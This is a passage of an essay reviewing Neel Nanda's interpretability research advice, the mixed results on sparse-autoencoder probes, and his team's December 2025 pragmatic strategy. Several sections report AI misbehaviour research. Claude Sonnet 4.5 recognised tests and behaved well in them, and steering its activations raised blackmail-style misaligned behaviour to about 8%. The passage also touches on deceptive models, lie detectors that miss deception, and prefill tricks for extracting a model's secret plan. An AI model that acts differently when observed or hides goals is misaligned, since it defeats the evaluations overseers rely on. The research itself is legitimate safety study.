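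The linear probe's near-perfect score also left SAEs almost no room to do better. The team could have learned this before testing any SAE by running the probe first. But they would have been encouraged even if SAEs had only come close to the probe's score, so the size of the gap was still informative.

Smith and colleagues also based the decision on other evidence. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried SAE probes on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. Their informal summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes promising results that kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline. Nanda was a co-author, so this isn't fully independent support, but other researchers had reported disappointing results for unlearning and for steering a model's behaviour. Smith and colleagues kept SAEs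 as a tool but stopped prioritising improvements to them. They planned instead to compare different versions of a model, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason before answering.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought the experiment tested the wrong claim. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, because the test also assumed that classifiers work better when they use only a few concepts. He preferred tests in which a person reads the SAE entries and decides which ones the classifier may use. He also thought that SAEs losing to a simple classifier should lower people's opinion of interpretability as a whole, not just of SAEs. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the report, said he had already become less optimistic about the whole field.

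Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent was a task people cared about, and that a large gap meant the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, for whatever reason. Another reader also questioned this, because the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the human definition. An SAE that found the model's concept would then do worse in the comparison even though it had worked as intended. The reader suggested asking whether SAEs could predict the model's next action, such as refusing a request.

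The report concedes much of this. The team was no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of prompts. The result was therefore weak evidence against SAEs by the standard Nanda set a month later, because it was fairly likely even if SAEs worked well. The team also couldn't tell whether the SAEs had missed the relevant concepts or whether harmful intent wasn't a combination of a few concepts. They hadn't ruled out the approach in Steinhardt's sense. But a team can reasonably move on to other work without proving that a direction is doomed, and several disappointing results together made a better case for doing so than this one alone.

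Some people told Nanda he was giving up on SAEs too early, and that they might overtake simpler methods in a year or two. He told 80,000 Hours that this could be true but was unfalsifiable, and that a method likely to be useful in two years is probably doing something useful now. He also said he had made the report slightly provocative because he wanted the field to shift its effort, and that people had misread it as a claim that SAEs were useless.

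Later research supports a narrower role for SAEs. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the negative results come from tasks where researchers already know which concept they want, and that SAEs are better at finding unknown concepts, such as what makes people click on a headline. Nanda had come to a similar view. Newer designs have helped little with known concepts; *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports only marginal gains over earlier SAEs on the same 113 datasets.

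In controlled experiments, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026, *Stop Probing, Start Coding*) found that SAEs fail mainly because they learn poor directions, not because of how they decide which directions are active. With the correct directions, a slower method recovered the underlying concepts almost perfectly, even in new combinations where a linear probe can fail. The flaw may therefore be fixable, but neither of the methods they tested could learn good directions when there were many concepts.

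In December 2025, Nanda's team released SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) cites a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviour. The team still gave fundamental SAE research low priority, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, but was willing to train a large new set for others to use.

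## From May 2025: readers' responses and Nanda's revisions

On the EA Forum, *My Research Process* got 36 points and one comment. On the Alignment Forum, Nanda's post had 20 points and no comments nine months later. In December 2025, a strategy post from his team drew 35 comments on LessWrong, according to Nanda's page there. By then he had changed parts of the April advice.

### Readers of the April posts

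geoffrey, the only commenter on the EA Forum, asked which categories Nanda uses to log his time, because research tasks are hard to categorise. geoffrey had become passable first at writing up results, then at testing hypotheses, then at exploring, and last at choosing problems, and asked whether the early stages of a project take longest to learn. In his later writing, Nanda agrees that choosing problems takes longest to learn, but he has beginners practise exploring and testing before they worry about writing up.

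One reader of the first post had been turning advice like this into standing instructions for AI coding agents. The reader tested them on a variation of an emergent misalignment experiment, in which training a model on insecure code makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Given only a short prompt and a link to the code, the agent had to retrain a model on part of the data. It succeeded with the new instructions but not with an older, simpler set.

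That is weak evidence for Nanda's advice. The reader had tuned the instructions on this one task about two months before Nanda's post, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was new, and hadn't tested how much the research principles contributed. The instructions also didn't cover starting a new research project, where Nanda's advice should matter most.

Another reader of the first post came from the humanities and had a thesis adviser who kept a note on the monitor that read "What is the argument?" This reader explores subjects in long conversations with a chatbot and finds that it never pursues an interest of its own, even when it sounds engaged. The reader also finds that its fluent answers invite more trust than they deserve. Both points are relevant to Nanda's suggestion that researchers ask a language model for alternative explanations. A model may list some, but the researcher still has to notice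 which one is worth following.

### How researchers learn taste

Nanda's advice on prioritisation depends on research taste, and he explains in his third post how people acquire it. He compares the process to training a neural network. Intuition starts poor and improves with examples, but examples are scarce because feedback on big decisions is slow. People can improve faster by finding more examples or by learning more from each one.

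He recommends learning more from each example by writing down a prediction before an experiment and asking afterwards whether the outcome came from luck, execution or judgement. The best source of extra examples is a mentor. Before asking whether to run experiment A or B, the student predicts the mentor's answer and the reasons for it, then looks into any difference. Nanda also repeats people's arguments back to them in his own words and asks what he has missed, which he calls one of his most effective ways of learning. Papers can also provide examples if the reader stops after the introduction and guesses the methods and results, but they are a biased sample because researchers seldom publish failures.

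A student who makes five such predictions at each of twelve weekly meetings can compare sixty predictions with the mentor's opinion. The student finds out only once, at the end of the project, whether the problem was a good choice. But if the mentor picks the better of two experiments 70% of the time, a student who learns to copy the mentor perfectly will also be right 70% of the time, and will make the same mistakes. To do better, the student has to learn from results. Nanda says that many mentors have poor taste, or taste that doesn't suit interpretability.

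Taste also includes knowledge of how models work, a view of what the field needs, and enough conviction to keep going after setbacks. Nanda thinks people usually become confident before their judgement is good enough to justify it. He often mentors people who are too attached to flawed ideas, and finds that seeing some of those ideas fail helps them a lot. A reader with experience of animal advocacy recognised the same problem in people there who never reconsidered their original approach.

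Another reader of the third post asked whether anyone can measure taste in the way AI forecasts assume. The scenario *AI 2027* relies on estimates such as a threefold gap in taste between a company's median researcher and its best. Nanda's account gives some reason for doubt. If taste is a set of skills that people learn at very different speeds, someone could be excellent at designing experiments but poor at choosing problems, and a single number would not show this.

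### The September 2025 guide

In September 2025 Nanda published a long guide for people entering mechanistic interpretability. In it he renames "moving fast" as "productivity", because he thought the old name might have confused people. He says the best researchers he has worked with get more than twice as much done as the good ones. He judges productivity over the long term, so exhaustion and careless work lower it. This answers the worry about haste better than his April response did, because a researcher who works fast but loses a week to a careless bug has not been productive.

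Nanda also added knowledge of the literature to the list. Researchers who lack it repeat old work, miss standard baselines and overlook explanations others have already proposed. He still recommends that beginners study only a few papers closely, but wants them to skim others and use language models to find relevant ones.

A newcomer who relies on the literature may also pick up a topic just as experienced researchers are leaving it. Nanda lists several past fads, including the study of small networks trained on arithmetic, and cites his own work on grokking as an example. He thinks this work showed that such networks can sometimes be understood, but doubts that more of it would reveal much about real language models.

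The guide sets limits for changing course, which the April post had left to judgement:

- In a practice project of one to five days, try another approach after two hours without learning anything, and consider another problem after two or three dead ends.
- In a larger project, try another approach after five hours without learning anything new, and seriously consider changing direction after two days.
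- Work in sprints of one to two weeks, and move to a different project after each one unless the current project looks truly promising.

Nanda offers no data for these numbers, and they can't suit every project. They are useful because people can tell that two days have passed without having to diagnose themselves. The word "learning" is the weak point, because a person absorbed in an odd result will feel that they are learning all the time.

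The guide also makes a stronger claim about scepticism, that an exciting result is more likely to be false than an ordinary one. Nanda's reason is that most true results are dull, while a fair number of false ones are exciting. Suppose 30% of a researcher's early results are true, and that 5% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones are exciting. The chance that an exciting result is true is then

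(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.10,

down from 0.3. The conclusion depends entirely on false results being exciting more often. That is plausible, because a bug can produce any pattern at all, but Nanda doesn't measure it. His third post, meanwhile, treats excitement as a useful guide to what to investigate. The two pieces of advice are compatible if excitement is a reason to look harder at a result and not a reason to believe it.

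He is also suspicious of his own papers, and says in a footnote that he is sure at least one he co-wrote in the previous year or two is substantially false. Even a careful author with many papers will probably have a wrong one. If each of twenty papers has a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A well-known co-author doesn't guarantee that a paper is sound, which matters to newcomers who might otherwise build on one of his without checking it.

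### Working with AI, and choosing scholars

In July 2025 Nanda told Wiblin that he had hardly used language models in his daily work until a few months earlier, when he set out to become an expert user. Because models tend to give flattering feedback, he tells them that someone else wrote his text and wants brutal criticism. The feedback on one blog post included a section headed "Slight Smugness". For questions he cares about, he asks several models and has one of them assess and combine the answers.

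A model told to be brutal will find fault with good work too. Its objections are useful as a list of things to check, but their existence is hardly evidence of a problem. In the September guide, Nanda says that asking a model to attack a research argument this way probably won't work but might help.

Nanda is much more confident about using language models for code. He thought that better models were a good part of why one group of his MATS scholars did so much better than the group six months before, though the two groups were also different people. If a model wrote most of the code for a key experiment, he advises researchers to rewrite it by hand before publication. He expected his advice on these tools to become outdated quickly. Google DeepMind had also set up a small engineering team to speed up its safety researchers' experiments, and Nanda told Wiblin that this had been very effective.

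Nanda also uses the mindsets to help decide whom he mentors. His call for applicants in summer 2025 asked for clear writing, good taste, technical skill, truth-seeking, scepticism and pragmatism. His ideal application states a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and teaches him something new. Speed isn't on the list, but it is tested by the 20-hour limit on applications and by the two-week sprint that largely decides who goes on to write a paper. When hiring for his own team, he finds productivity important but very hard to judge in an interview. Weak engineering, which the April mindsets don't cover, is one of the most common reasons for turning down a promising researcher.

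### December 2025: testing insights on a task

The largest revision came in December 2025, when Nanda's team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team wanted its work to help artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most tasks, turn out well. It had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks as its main aim. It now starts from a "north star", an intermediate goal on the way to safe AGI, and then chooses a proxy task that researchers can attempt on today's models and score objectively. A proxy task is good enough if success at it would convince the researcher of real progress towards the north star.

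In April, Nanda advised researchers to guard against false results by continuing to look for other explanations. A proxy task adds a check that doesn't depend on their thinking of those explanations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post came out, Nanda says that an objective task makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves about whether an insight is true, and that the task's link to a north star makes a true insight more likely to be useful.

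The team had learned this from its own mistakes. For the first half of 2024 it had tried to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active entries. The scores improved, but nobody knew how they related to the method's usefulness, and Nanda says he learned little in those months. The team learned much more once it asked what the method could do. It had taken too long, by the standard of the April post, to look for a quick test that could have shown the direction was failing.

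The team's leading example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, such as blackmail, the model's rate had fallen to 0%, because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers at Anthropic took the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and subtracted its activations on a prompt about talking to a real user. They then removed some of this difference while the model took the tests:

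*h*′ = *h* − *c*·(*h*(test) − *h*(real user))

Here *h* is the model's activations and *c* sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The north star is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, and the proxy task is to stop a current model from doing so.

Another explanation is that the subtracted difference might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case the intervention would have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Nanda's team doesn't believe this but accepts that researchers must check for it. Checking isn't simple because several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone. Those vectors may have removed only the remarks and not the awareness, or the vector that did lead to blackmail may have done more than remove awareness.

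Researchers can also find the proxy task at the end of a project. Two MATS scholars supervised by Nanda wanted to know what a model learns from being trained to reason before answering. They compared the original model's next-word predictions with the reasoning model's. The large differences were concentrated in a few places, especially at the start of sentences beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. The original model could continue these sentences quite well, so the scholars guessed that it could already backtrack but had not learned when to.

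To test this, they let the original model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, as they had predicted from their guess. Because the prediction could have failed, this was stronger evidence than a labelled diagram of the model's internals would have been. The team advises against relying only on results stated in interpretability's own terms.

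The team sets a time limit for work driven by curiosity, ideally two weeks. Researchers who have no proxy task by then may extend the limit once, and otherwise they should try a different approach or problem. The team starts with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only if these fail.

### Objections to the pragmatic approach

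Jack Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic group behind the Sonnet work, finds objective tasks useful for checking a finding but not for guiding research. His group's work on test awareness began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Nanda's team presents that work as a good example of a project planned from a goal, but it didn't happen that way. Researchers on another project he supervised spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, then found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project before they found it.

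The team replied that Lindsey's group has excellent research taste and early access to new models, where almost any exploration may turn up something, and that most readers have neither. This is reasonable, but it makes the time limit a rule for people whose judgement is still unproven rather than a general principle of good research.

A commenter on the strategy post argued more broadly that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around its uses. The team conceded that this might be true and said its own members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven work to do. It wanted some of the field to continue such work, but thought researchers already favour it because they enjoy it. It also said that the two-week limit is a point for deciding whether to continue, and that people can keep the problem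 and change the approach.

How much harm a limit does depends on how early good ideas show promise. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas are good, each needs 12 weeks to complete, and 10% of the bad ones look promising after two weeks.

| Policy | Weeks spent | Good ideas completed | Weeks per good idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every idea 12 weeks | 1,200 | 10 | 120 |
| Stop after 2 weeks unless promising; 60% of good ideas look promising | 350 | 6 | 58 |
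| The same, but only 20% of good ideas look promising | 310 | 2 | 155 |

With these numbers, the limit saves time if more than about 26% of good ideas look promising within two weeks. The critics can still object that the calculation assumes all good ideas are equally valuable. If the breakthroughs are among those that take longer, researchers using the limit could lose most of the value even though they save a lot of time.

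David Bau of Northeastern University, whose lab Nanda recommends to students, also defended curiosity. He was asked about the strategy post at a conference workshop, and in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) he answered by comparing the field's situation to a 17th-century transformation on Murano, the Venetian glassmaking island.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, posted four days after the strategy post, defends the aim of understanding networks completely. Its author, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal view, argues that knowing the mechanism helps most when researchers can't distinguish between hypotheses from a model's outward behaviour. The author also points to progress in finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task, that are simpler and describe the network more faithfully. Commenters mostly hoped the field would pursue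 both approaches. Nanda's team doesn't object to that but wants ambitious work to show its value on tasks too.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* casts doubt on whether the two aims can coexist. It argues that once a field measures itself by a task, researchers pursue the score at the expense of understanding. Its example is methods that translate activations into words. Nobody can trace which part of the activations led to a given explanation, and the explanation may be invented. The team answers that a task can itself test understanding, for instance by asking researchers to find a hidden goal in a model or the smallest change to a prompt that stops a bad behaviour. But people can sometimes predict such things from experience with a model, without knowing the mechanism.

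Another risk is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it. The team gives the example of a lie detector that scores well by catching models that write "I should lie now" but misses careful deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the new approach, considers this the main risk. Even honestly picking the method with the highest score causes some of the problem. If each score is the sum of the method's true value and an independent error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the winning method's lead over the average method is error. Choosing from more methods raises the winning score without changing that fraction.

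A second review, *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, objects that the team never explains how a researcher would notice that a proxy has stopped tracking its goal. This is largely right. The team tells researchers to ask regularly how a proxy and its goal could diverge and to test on different data, but this relies on the kind of self-questioning that proxy tasks were supposed to reduce.

Commenters also disagreed about which tasks make good proxies. One preferred models deliberately trained to have a dangerous property, because future systems will differ from current ones in important ways. For example, researchers can sometimes extract a secret from a model by forcing it to begin its answer with a phrase like "My secret plan is". A more capable model might recognise this trick, so success today could be misleading. The commenter suggested training a current model to recognise it.

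One of the post's authors accepted using artificial models to test for a specific, expected property, but doubted that open-ended exploration of them would reveal much about real models. The commenter agreed about exploration, but still thought that people developing new methods should test them mainly on artificial models.
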